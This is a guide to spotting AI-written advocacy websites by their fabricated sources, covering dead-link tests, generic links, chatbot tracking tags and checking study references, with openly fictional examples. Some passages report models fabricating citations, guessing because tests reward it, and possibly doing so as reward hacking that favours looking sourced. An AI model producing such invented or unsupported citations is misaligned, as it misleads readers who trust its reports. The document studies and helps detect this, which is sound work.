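# Detecting AI-written advocacy websites by their fabricated sources

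## How false sources get into AI-written advocacy sites

An advocacy site promotes a cause, policy, company, candidate or state, openly or not. Some sites announce their purpose on the front page, and others look like local newspapers or research institutes. Anyone can now fill such a site using a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT runs on one. An LLM writes a fluent article in seconds, with links, footnotes, quotations, case names and percentages that make it look researched. Some of these refer to things that don't exist. A fabricated source is a cited link, study, article, case or quotation that never existed, whether a model or a person invented it.

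Sources are a good place to test such a page because they have a right answer, unlike the argument around them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) make this point about bibliographies in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, noting that an author list either matches the published one or does not. The primary record is the place that keeps the original, such as a journal, newspaper archive, court docket, transcript or official dataset.

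### Advocacy sites and content farms

A content farm publishes cheap articles in bulk to earn advertising money, while an advocacy site is meant to persuade. The two overlap, since an advocacy site can carry ads and a content farm can publish propaganda.

The best-known list of AI content farms comes from NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells its data to advertisers and technology firms. A site goes on the list if it meets three criteria:

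1. A substantial portion of its content comes from AI, according to an AI-text detector (software that estimates whether a model wrote a text) made by the firm Pangram Labs.
2. The site does not clearly disclose this.
3. An average reader would assume from the presentation that human writers or journalists produced the content.

NewsGuard's analysts then review the detector's results and remove the mistakes. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues maintain the company's public tracker, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, which adds a fourth criterion: strong evidence that the content is published without significant human oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in the articles. A fabricated source is similar evidence that oversight was lacking.

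By March 2026 NewsGuard's list held 3,006 sites in 16 languages, more than double the number a year before, and NewsGuard put the growth at 300 to 500 sites a month. NewsGuard's index of reports, whose newest entries date from August 2026, gives a later count of 3,749. If that count is from August, the list grew by only about 150 sites a month after March. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports a much larger number, more than 15,000 in French alone. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) cites data from the ad-measurement firm DoubleVerify showing that the number of domains with low-quality AI content rose more than fivefold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

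None of these figures is a count of advocacy sites. NewsGuard's list covers news and information sites, so a lobby group's openly partisan website would not normally appear on it, even if a model wrote all of it. An advocacy site disguised as a news outlet might. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes advocacy sites of this kind, which were of unknown origin and promoted candidates in key US House races while posing as local news outlets.

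### Invention from memory

A false source gets into an advocacy page in one of four ways: a model invents it while writing from memory, a model garbles a page it retrieved, a model or a person copies it from another bad page, or a person makes it up on purpose.

LLMs invent sources from memory because of how they write. In pretraining, the first stage of building an LLM, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next word from the words before it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that no sentence in that training text is labelled true or false. To write, the model repeatedly predicts which words are likely to come next and adds one of them to the text so far.

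Suppose the text so far argues that rent caps slow down building, and the prompt asked for sources. A surname is a likely next word. After it come a year in brackets, a title made of the topic's usual words, a journal that publishes papers with such titles, and volume and page numbers. Each piece is plausible given the pieces before it, but the program never looks anything up, so the reference has the right form whether or not the work exists.

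*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1, when asked for recent papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis, returned a 2010 article titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and ten pages. No such article exists. Some of the surnames, the opening of the title and the journal belong to different real publications, and the rest is made up. A mixed reference like this, with real parts that do not belong together, can pass a careless check because a search for the journal or one of the authors succeeds.

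A language model can get the form of a citation right and the facts wrong because spelling and brackets follow regular patterns, which it can learn from enough text, while the volume an article appeared in follows no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof of this. It treats a model as a classifier that separates true statements from plausible false ones by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least roughly twice the rate at which this classifier misclassifies statements. Where the training text offers no pattern to learn, the classifier must do badly, so the model must generate falsehoods. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of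 birthdays wrong. A report mentioned once on a single web page is the same sort of fact.

The errors therefore cluster around obscure material. In Niimi's sample of 100 computer-science references, accuracy rose with how often other papers had cited the work. It began to climb at around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word. Titles and first authors came right earliest, journals and numbers much later, and years hardly at all. That is a small sample from one model, but Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found the same dependence on a larger scale, with 38 models and 8,913 references on 24 topics. They scored the accuracy of each reference from 0 to 1 and fitted

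quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of the model's adjustable parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are constants estimated from the data. Small models and rare topics give bad references, and each tenfold increase in P or S moves the score a fixed distance along the curve. Across the 16 models in the main fit, the two quantities explained 60% of the variation. Advocacy sites often deal with a county ballot measure, a single factory or one bill in one legislature, and this is just where S is small.

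Models sometimes admit that they have no source. OpenAI argues that they do this too rarely because most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so developers end up with models that guess. On one test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. The older model still scored slightly higher on accuracy, 24% against 22%. Models do seem to have some internal capacity to hold back. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al.) identified internal signals that track whether a model recognises a name. Altering these signals could make a chatbot invent details about unknown names when it would otherwise have refused to answer.

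The prompt also strongly affects whether a model fabricates sources. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put questions to ten commercial models without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. If that holds for the models behind advocacy sites, an invented bibliography usually means that the prompt, whether written by hand or taken from a template, included a request for one. Naboulsi (2026) tested the effect of such a request in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Adding a line that asked for at least two academic citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation from 34% to 74% in models that had gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the raw models, the share fell from 9% to under 1%, partly because they rarely cite anything. A control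 prompt that asked only for a longer answer produced much less fabrication than the request for citations, so length does not explain the effect.

Naboulsi suspected that post-training rewards answers that merely look sourced, but concluded that the experiment had not proved this, since models simply following the instruction would produce the same result. The experiment also tested only openly downloadable models of modest size. The cause matters less to someone judging a website than the fact that telling a chatbot to "add sources" can make a page less reliable.

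### Garbling after a web search

Many chatbots can now search the web. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the text of those pages is added to the material from which the model predicts its next words. This helps, often a lot, because that material may now include the right title, but two weaknesses remain.

A model may never search for sources. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Searching did not always improve accuracy. On the prompts where each model chose to search, GPT-5.3-chat's factual accuracy on a five-point scale was 3.50 with search and 2.81 with search switched off, while Claude's was 3.29 with search and 3.41 without it. Some claims in the answers came from pages that the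 model retrieved but did not cite. Others apparently came from memory, and those tended to be less accurate. An article with working links may still contain a reference that the model did not take from any page.

The other weakness is that the model writes each reference word by word instead of copying what it finds, and can introduce errors as it does so. Connecting a model to a database does not prevent these errors, according to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), because the model may still corrupt the records while processing them. Rao and Callison-Burch asked three models, all with search switched on, for the bibliographic entries of 931 real papers, and about half the entries were fully correct. Some of the others had the wrong author, title and venue together, as though another paper had replaced the right one, while some had a single wrong field. The fully correct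 share rose to 78% when the researchers had a separate tool fetch the official record and let the model revise its entry against it.

A garbled citation, such as one with a wrong year or a missing co-author, can usually still be traced to a real work. Unsupported citations are more dangerous. They have a working link to a real source that does not support the page's claim, so checking whether the source exists will not catch them.

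### Copying from another bad page

A false source can also arrive second-hand. Naser describes this in academic writing, where authors copy an invented reference from a published paper without looking for the original. The same mistake can then appear in several bibliographies, so only the primary record can confirm that the work exists.

Websites copy in the same way, often automatically. In one case NewsGuard traced, an AI-generated site rewrote a satirical article about the Israeli prime minister's supposed psychiatrist, and the invented story spread as news. Chatbots that search the web can also spread false material. Huo found that ChatGPT's answers drew on the imitation local news sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Flynn and Fischer describe brands and publishers competing to influence what chatbots recommend. Someone who builds an advocacy page with a chatbot may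 therefore cite another advocacy page in good faith. That citation is not a fabricated source in the sense used here, because the page exists, but the page has no real source behind it.

### Deliberate invention

Finally, a person may make the source up. NewsGuard has linked 358 of the sites on its list to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that publishes false stories on sites resembling local newspapers in the United States and Europe. Forgery of this kind is much older than LLMs, which mainly make it easier by generating the byline, quotations and supporting detail for a person's false claim.

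A deliberate fabrication can look exactly like a model's mistake. In October 2025, a content farm called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship over the halftime performer, though Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. Nothing in the story shows whether a model made up the threat unprompted or an owner ordered it to get clicks.

### What a fabricated source shows

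A fabricated source shows that nobody honestly checked it before publication. By itself, it does not show that a machine wrote the page or that anyone meant to deceive. A person can write every sentence of an article and paste a chatbot's bibliography underneath, or copy a fabricated reference from someone else's article.

Honest people publish invented citations even in places with far more checking than a campaign website. Niimi cites a review of papers from three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, which found nearly 300 that had passed expert review with at least one invented citation. Probably few of their authors set out to lie, since a fake reference gains an author little and could end a career.

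Failing to find a source is weaker evidence than confirming that it was fabricated, because databases often lack small reports, old newspapers and lower-court rulings. Calling a genuine source fake is a false positive, and so is labelling a human writer's text as machine-made.

### Five kinds of false source

False sources on advocacy sites fall into five kinds, and a single page could contain all of them. The examples below come from a fictional campaign against rent caps in a fictional town, Port Ellery, and every name and number is invented.

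| Kind | Example (invented for illustration) | Primary record |
|---|---|---|
| Link | A link to a "2022 Rental Market Review" on the town's website returns an error, and the town never issued such a review. | The town's website and archived copies of it |
| Study | Harlan and Voss, "Rent Caps and New Construction in Mid-Sized Towns", appears under the name of a real journal that never printed it. | The journal's own table of contents |
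| Published article or quotation | A former mayor "wrote in the *Port Ellery Courier*" that the caps were a mistake, but the paper ran no such piece. | The newspaper's archive |
| Court case | *Delmar Tenants' Union v. Town of Port Ellery* has a year and a docket number, but no court ever heard it. | The court's docket |
| Figure | "Rents rose 41% in four years, according to the housing department", where the department's table gives 14%. | The official dataset |

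Unlike the other four, the figure has a real source, so it is an unsupported citation. Links need a few terms of their own, because web addresses also stop working for innocent reasons. A dead link returns an error or fails to connect. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) defines a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of dated copies of web pages, holds a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it holds none. A generic link works but leads to a home page or section page instead of the document cited.

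## Dead links and links that lead nowhere specific

Links are the easiest citations to check, because anyone can click on them, but the results are harder to interpret. Links on legitimate pages also break over time, and a working link may lead to a page that has nothing to do with the claim.

### The Wayback Machine test

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch describe the test that separates stale links from hallucinated ones. Suppose someone runs it on the link to the "2022 Rental Market Review" in the fictional campaign against rent caps in Port Ellery.

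1. **Request the page.** A browser does this at each click. A program can send a lighter request that asks the town's server only for a status code, and make a full request if the server refuses.
2. **Read the status code.** This is a three-digit number. A 200 means success, 404 means that the server has nothing at that address, 403 means that it refuses access, and 429 means that the visitor has sent too many requests. Codes from 500 upwards mean that the server itself has failed. There may be no code at all, for example if nobody owns the domain name any more.
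3. **Query the archive.** If the code is 404, the checker pastes the address into the Wayback Machine, which lists its saved copies by date.
4. **Label the link.**

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch released the test as urlhealth, a free program of 83 lines, which uses these labels:

| Status code | Copy in the Wayback Machine | Label in urlhealth | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Not needed | Live | The address works |
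| 404 | Yes, from any date | Dead | Stale link |
| 404 | None | Likely hallucinated | Hallucinated link |
| Any other code, or no connection | Not needed | Unknown | Undecided; a person has to look |

The label "dead" is confusing here, because in urlhealth it covers only stale links.

The Port Ellery link returns a 404 and has no archived copy, so urlhealth would label it likely hallucinated. A person can also check the Wayback Machine's list of addresses saved under the same domain. If it includes the town's 2021 and 2023 reviews at addresses of the same form, the town may well have published one for 2022 that the archive missed. If it includes no rental reviews from any year, the link is probably made up. The housing department could confirm by email whether the review exists. Checking the list of saved addresses also works for newspaper articles, though the paper's own archive is a better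 record.

### How often models' links fail

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch applied the test to two sets of links. The first came from DRBench, which has 100 research questions in English and Chinese and saved answers from 23 systems, ten of which they analysed. For the second, they put ExpertQA's 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields to three models and collected 168,021 links. Their abstract gives 53,090 links for DRBench, but the ten systems produced only 23,269. The larger number probably includes the systems they left out.

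Depending on the DRBench system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were hallucinated. Deep research agents, which search many times and write a long report, had a pooled hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for search-augmented models, which search once and answer. However, that comparison included only two agents. Google's had the highest rate of any system and supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, while OpenAI's had a lower rate than the average search-augmented model.

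On ExpertQA, 8.2% of links were dead, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. These links came from the records of each provider's search tool, not from the text of the answers, so the dead links are probably due as much to out-of-date search indexes as to fabrication.

All of these models date from 2024 and 2025. Amani and colleagues applied the same categories to the links that three 2026 models gave in response to their 1,000 test prompts. The first three rows below come from the older study and the last three from the newer one.

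| System | Links | Dead | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight search-augmented models | 7,839 | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,790 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 534 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 4,406 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Amani and colleagues also studied 171,264 real conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The share of hallucinated links ranged from 0.3% on Grok to 1.9% on ChatGPT. The two studies are not a clean before-and-after comparison, because the questions differed and the newer study classed 7–12% of links as undecided. Even so, the undecided links could explain the drop only if most of them were invented, and there is good evidence below that most are fine.

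The people behind an advocacy site may not use a current model, though. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch cite a study of medical questions in which models without web access gave valid links only 40–70% of the time. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. Links from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models worked at least 94% of the time, compared with 84% for the open model OSS-120B and 81% for Llama 4 Maverick. Hallucinated links are therefore most likely on pages made with an old or small model, or without web search. A page from a current chatbot may have none, even if much else on it is wrong.

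### Real pages that fail the test

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, meaning that the true rates are probably higher. This is doubtful because their test labels a real page's address hallucinated if the page has disappeared and the Wayback Machine never saved it. They acknowledge this error but think that errors in the opposite direction outweigh it.

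The size of the error depends on how many real links are dead and how many of those have no archived copy:

share labelled hallucinated = h + (1 − h) × d × u

Here h is the share of links that are invented, d is the share of real links that are dead, and u is the share of those dead links that have no copy. The formula assumes that every invented address returns an error.

The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) gives values for d and u from 5.4 million addresses that the Pew Research Center had drawn from web crawls and Wikipedia pages. Of these, 26% were dead, including 16% with copies in the Wayback Machine and about 10% without, so d is 0.26 and u is about 0.38. Almost all of the addresses once led to real pages, so h is close to zero, yet the test would label about one in ten of them hallucinated. That is as high as most of the rates for the 2024 and 2025 models.

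One in ten is too high for links from a chatbot, because the Pew addresses go back to 2013, while models mostly cite pages that search engines still list. The donated ChatGPT conversations give a better estimate. ChatGPT's search tool had returned 159,580 of the cited links, so a page presumably existed at each of them, at least when the search engine indexed it, yet the test labelled 2.0% of them hallucinated. Only 0.97% of the links that did not come from the search tool, which are the ones the model could have invented, got that label. Most of the "hallucinated" links in these conversations were therefore probably real pages that the Wayback Machine had missed.

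Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch seem to have missed few dead links. They did not count links that returned a 403 as dead, though some could be. But when they opened 600 undecided links in an automated browser, only 0.3% of the 383 that had originally returned a 403 were dead. Their main study did count failed connections as dead, and in the same audit 52% of those links belonged to working sites, so their rates are better read as rough estimates than as minimums.

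Some of their results are still hard to explain unless the models made up the links. Four OpenAI search models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families produced a total of about 110 dead links, and the Wayback Machine had no copy of any of them. If the links had pointed to ordinary pages that later disappeared, it should have had copies of around 60%.

The same reasoning helps with a single website. One dead link with no archived copy is weak evidence of fabrication, since by the Internet Archive's figures about 38% of real dead links have no copy. If a page has five dead links, the chance that all five are real and none has a copy is at most 0.38⁵, or under 1%, provided the links are independent. Links to the same site are not independent, because a site that blocks the archive's crawler will have no copies of anything, so they should count as one.

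The age of the citing page matters too. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of pages from 2013 were gone a decade later. Only 8% of pages that existed in 2023 were gone by that October, according to Price (2024) in *New Report From Pew Research*. It is therefore ordinary for a third of the links on a ten-year-old campaign page to be dead, but unusual on a page from last month unless its author cited very old sources. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a guide for the encyclopedia's editors, treats several broken links in a new article as a strong sign of AI writing, particularly if web archives have no copies.

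### What misleads the check

Many sites refuse requests from programs while serving people normally. In the ExpertQA data, between 7% and 17% of each model's links returned a 403, mostly from academic publishers such as ScienceDirect. Reddit limits how fast a program can send requests, and 18% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit. Counting all of those as dead would have raised its dead-link rate from 8.5% to 26.7%, although the ones the researchers tried one at a time opened normally. Of the 600 undecided links in the audit, 32% opened normally, 57% led to a paywall, bot check or similar barrier on a working site, and 11% were dead. Anyone who runs a link checker over an advocacy site should therefore open each failure by hand in an ordinary browser before calling it dead.

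A paywall or login page shows that the site exists but not that the article does, since some sites put the same barrier in front of any address. The article's title usually appears above the barrier. If it doesn't, searching for the title on the publisher's site or getting access through a library will usually show whether the article exists. The Internet Archive is less help here. It lists paywalls, logins, bot-blocking and script-heavy pages among the reasons it cannot save everything, and 18% of the Pew addresses were live but had no archived copy.

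Other faults make an invented address look real. Some servers return a 200 status code with a page that reads "not found", an error called a soft 404. Other sites redirect every unknown address to their home page. A program that reads only the status code will label both live. The Wayback Machine may also have saved the error page or the redirect, which makes an invented link look like a real one that has since died. Someone has to open the archived copy to see whether it contains the document. A redirect also shows in the address bar, where the address will differ from the one on the advocacy page.

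Human mistakes can produce dead links too. Wikipedia's guide mentions addresses that lost their first or last few characters in copying, and addresses that software has corrupted. It also says that a link may work for some readers and not others, such as a link to a journal article that opens only through a university library. A server may also be down temporarily, so it is worth trying the link again a day later before accusing anyone of fabrication.

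### Generic links

One draft quoted in Wikipedia's guide cites a 2024 ranking from KLAS Research, "Top Performing RCM Vendors", and links only to the firm's home page. The ranking may be real, but the link doesn't show that it is, and no check for dead links would flag it.

Models probably produce generic links for the same reason that they get volume numbers wrong. An organisation's home page appears in the training text thousands of times, while the full address of one of its reports may appear once, so the model is more likely to produce the home page. People also link to home pages, out of laziness or because they expect the report to move, so a generic link is weaker evidence of AI writing than a hallucinated one. A page where every citation links to a home page is more suspicious, since someone who had read the documents would have had at least some of their addresses.

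The reader has to treat a generic link as no link at all and search for the document by its title, first with the organisation's own search box, then with a search engine restricted to that site, and then in archived copies of the organisation's publications page from around the claimed date. In the Port Ellery example, a link to the housing department's front page would support the "2022 Rental Market Review" only if the review turned up somewhere on the department's site, past or present. The same applies to section pages. A newspaper's "Housing" page shows different articles every day, so even an honest writer's source will have dropped off it.

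A real report can be hard to find because organisations remove old ones and site search boxes are often poor, but the page's writer should be able to supply the exact address on request. Wikipedia's guide also suggests asking about links that appear fabricated, since a writer who can give the right address and explain the error has probably made an ordinary mistake.

### Tracking tags

Chatbots, like marketers, add tags to web addresses so that the destination site can count where its visitors came from. According to Wikipedia's guide, ChatGPT may add `utm_source=chatgpt.com` or `utm_source=openai`, Microsoft's Copilot may add `utm_source=copilot.com`, and Grok uses `referrer=grok.com`. Gemini and Claude add such tags less often. If a site's author pastes the address unchanged, the tag stays in the published link, where anyone can see it by hovering over the link or copying it.

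The tags show that a chatbot probably supplied the link. Wikipedia's guide calls them definitive proof that ChatGPT was involved, which is slightly too strong, because a person could have copied a tagged link from someone else's page. The guide is right that a tag does not prove the chatbot wrote the text, since some people use a chatbot only to find sources for their own writing. Wikipedia's editors can check an article's edit history to see whether the text or the link came first. Readers of an advocacy site can at best compare archived copies of the page.

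A ChatGPT tag on a link is not evidence that the source is fake. In a March 2025 test, ChatGPT tagged links from its web search but not links in an article it wrote without searching. The test is recorded in *Investigate reliability of using UTM source to detect AI pastes*, a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker for Wikipedia's software. If ChatGPT still works this way, a tagged link is more likely than an untagged one to lead to a real page, because it came from search results.

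A link without a tag could still have come from a chatbot. In the 2025 test, Copilot, Gemini and Grok added no tags on their own, though Wikipedia's guide has since listed Copilot and Grok. *Why is ChatGPT not accurately detected as a source*, a help page from the web analytics company Piano, says only that ChatGPT "often" adds one. Anyone can also delete the tags with a single search-and-replace.

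Leftover codes are stronger evidence that a chatbot wrote the surrounding text. When someone copies and pastes an answer from ChatGPT, a clickable source sometimes turns into a code such as `turn0search0` or `oaicite`, usually at the end of the sentence the source was meant to support. Wikipedia's guide also lists unfilled blanks, such as `INSERT_SOURCE_URL`, where an address should be. Such a blank means that nobody ever opened the source from that page.

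### Why a working link proves little

Site owners can run the Wayback Machine test as easily as readers can, or have a model do it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch had three models answer 435 of the ExpertQA questions with a tool, urlhealth, that let them check their links and replace the bad ones before finishing. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

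The true rates were probably somewhat higher. In a fuller breakdown, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's final links were stale and 1.8% were likely hallucinated, for a total of 2.4% dead. Another 10–20% of each model's links remained undecided, and if about a tenth of those were dead, as in the audit, the rates would rise by one or two points. The tool, urlhealth, also needs a capable model. The small model GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, sometimes through 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. Still, a site whose owner has used urlhealth with a capable model will pass nearly any check for dead links.

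The experiment did not test whether the surviving links supported the answers. Onweller and colleagues tested this on other models, using 130 research questions. A program paired each citation with the sentences before it and fetched the linked page, and an LLM judged whether the page backed the claim. For the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, 94–100% of links worked and 81–96% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39–77% of claims had support. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the judge found support for fewer than half of its claims. The method is fairly harsh. It counts a claim as unsupported if the judge is uncertain, and it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the link may not have been meant to cover. Even with a generous allowance for this, unsupported claims often have a working link to a page on the right topic.

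The models' claims were supported less often when they searched more. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make up to 150 tool calls instead of 2, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked at every search depth, so a long list of live links doesn't show that the claims are supported.

Human checkers have found the same pattern. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, ran 3,078 new articles from its courses through an AI-text detector, which flagged 178. Staff spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of them had invented sources, the problem staff had expected to find. More than two thirds contained claims that did not appear in the real source cited for them, and in most of the flagged articles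 this was true of nearly every cited sentence. The students were writing under Wikipedia's sourcing rules, whereas an advocacy site has no such rules and its owner has a reason to prefer the version of a fact that helps the cause.

A reader can check a link by opening the page and finding the passage that supports the claim. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes a similar standard, which is to ask the writer to quote the paragraph behind each claim. Searching the page for a name or number from the claim is quickest, but a search for "14%" will miss "14 per cent" and "one in seven", and the writer may have calculated a percentage from a table that never states it. If nothing turns up, the page may have changed since the writer cited it, so the Wayback Machine's copy from nearest the citation date is the fairer version to read.

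## Studies and reports that do not exist

A reader can check a reference to a study even without a link, because the reference contains half a dozen details, most of which can be looked up. A model that invents a study has to make all the details agree.

### The parts of a reference

The fictional campaign against rent caps in Port Ellery cites a study by Harlan and Voss. This is its full reference, in which every detail, including the journal, is fictional:

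> Harlan, T. and Voss, E. (2021). "Rent Caps and New Construction in Mid-Sized Towns." *Journal of Town Housing*, 34(2), 211–229. DOI: 10.5555/jth.2021.211

Here 34 is the volume (usually one year's issues), 2 is the issue, and 211–229 are the pages. The DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code that the publisher registers for an article along with its title, authors and journal. Every DOI starts with "10." and a number for the organisation that registered it. The publisher chooses the part after the slash and often builds it from the journal's abbreviation and the year, so a model can write a convincing DOI without knowing a real one.

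| Part | Where to check it | What a fake often looks like |
|---|---|---|
| DOI | The DOI Foundation's lookup page | Opens nothing, or opens another paper |
| Title | Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar; PubMed for medicine | No exact match, but several similar titles |
| Authors | Their own publication lists | Real people who never wrote this paper |
| Journal, volume, issue, pages | The journal's contents page | The pages hold a different article, or the issue has no such pages |
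| Year | The journal's contents page | The volume came out in another year |

Most academic publishers register their DOIs with Crossref, whose records are free to search. OpenAlex, a free index of research, covers more open-access work and more preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review. Semantic Scholar, a search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, covers computer science and biomedicine especially well. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index, has a citation matcher that takes a journal, volume and first page and returns the article actually printed there. PubMed holds very little housing economics, though, so not finding Harlan and Voss there would not be evidence that the study is fake. The journal's contents page is the primary record and is more reliable than the four databases, which all contain mistakes.

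Small differences between a reference and its record are normal. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives matching rules for an automated checker, which a person can use too. The title of an academic work has to match word for word, apart from capitals, punctuation and hyphens. Authors may be listed in a different order, with initials only or cut short by "et al.", provided the surnames agree. The year may differ by up to two years if a preprint was later published in a journal. An entry in another paper's bibliography does not count as a match. The rules are looser for web pages and government documents, which people cite less exactly.

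### What the fakes look like

In a wholly invented reference, the title matches no real work and the authors may not exist either. A mixed reference might combine a housing economist's name, a real journal and a made-up title on a subject the economist writes about. Other references are garbled versions of real ones, which people also produce.

A fabricated citation can also carry a real DOI that belongs to a different article. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), which presents a checking tool, mentions an audit of biomedical papers that found such mismatched DOIs among the fabrications. These citations pass any check for dead links because the DOI opens a genuine article.

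A false title may differ from a real one by only one word. Shi and colleagues list three kinds of false title: a real title with a key term swapped, a paraphrase of a real title, and a new title on the same topic. Swapped terms are hard to catch because search engines and checking tools tolerate small differences.

Fake references often name well-known researchers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared invented references in scientific papers with real ones from the same month and field. When the invented references named real researchers, those researchers had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the researchers named in the real references. Prominent researchers usually have public lists of their work, which makes these references easier to check.

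### A worked example

A check of the Harlan and Voss reference might go as follows. The results are as fictional as the reference.

1. **Look up the DOI.** It opens an article about silt in small harbours. The site's author may have copied the code wrongly, so the check continues.
2. **Search for the title.** Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar have no exact match. The closest is "Rent Control and New Construction in Mid-Sized Cities" by Harlan and Ortiz, which came out in a different journal in 2018.
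3. **Open the journal's contents page.** Volume 34 of the *Journal of Town Housing* dates from 2019, and its second issue ends on page 190. The 2021 volume has nothing by Harlan or Voss.
4. **Check the authors.** Harlan's university page lists the 2018 article and nothing written with Voss.
5. **Ask.** Harlan confirms by email that there is no such paper.

The contents page is enough to show that the reference is wrong, because the issue does not have the pages cited. The site's owner might reply that they meant to cite the 2018 article. The reader would then have to open that article, and if Harlan and Ortiz found that rent control had no effect on building, the corrected reference would cite a real article that does not support the site's claim.

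### How often models invent studies

Naser measured how often ten commercial models get references wrong when they write from memory. The models listed papers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program extracted 69,557 references from their answers, searched for each in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and scored the best match from 0 to 100:

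score = 100 × (0.6T + 0.2A + 0.2Y)

T is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both titles. A is the overlap between the lists of surnames, and Y is the agreement between the years. Naser counted references that scored at least 80 as real and the rest as hallucinated.

The closest match for the Harlan and Voss reference is the 2018 article. The titles share six words out of ten, counting "mid-sized" as one word, which gives 36 points. One of the two surnames matches, which adds about 10 more, and the year adds no points. The reference scores about 46 and fails.

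By this standard, the share of hallucinated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates overstate how often the models invented references. A genuine reference that omits a subtitle making up half its title could score only 70, even with the right authors and year. Naser called scores from 65 to 79 "probable" matches, and 58% of the references counted as hallucinated were in this band. An LLM with web search looked up 75 of the probable matches and judged 71 of them real. If probable matches count as real, the range shrinks to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and Haiku 4.5 drops to 22.8%.

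The formula can also score a reference too high, since a correct title and year earn 80 points even if every author is wrong. Still, the lower range is probably closer to the truth, because most references scoring below 65 were corrupted versions of real titles, and only about 2.5% of all 69,557 references resembled nothing in the databases.

By the strict standard, 74.1% of references failed when the prompt asked the models for "recent and influential" papers, compared with 55.0% when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. Naser attributes the difference to recent papers appearing less often in the training text. Someone building a campaign page will usually want recent evidence, which these models were worst at supplying. Both rates are above the overall average of 42%, presumably because other prompts gave the models a list of real papers to choose from. All ten were small or mid-range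 models without web search, so the rates do not carry over to a chatbot that looks things up.

### Judging a reference by its wording

Naser also trained a classifier to spot the hallucinated references from their text alone, using 27 features such as the number of authors, the length of the journal's name and whether there was a DOI. On average, the hallucinated references had fewer authors than the real ones (1.81 against 2.07), used "et al." less often (5% against 22%) and had slightly more recent dates. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that invented references in published work list fewer authors.

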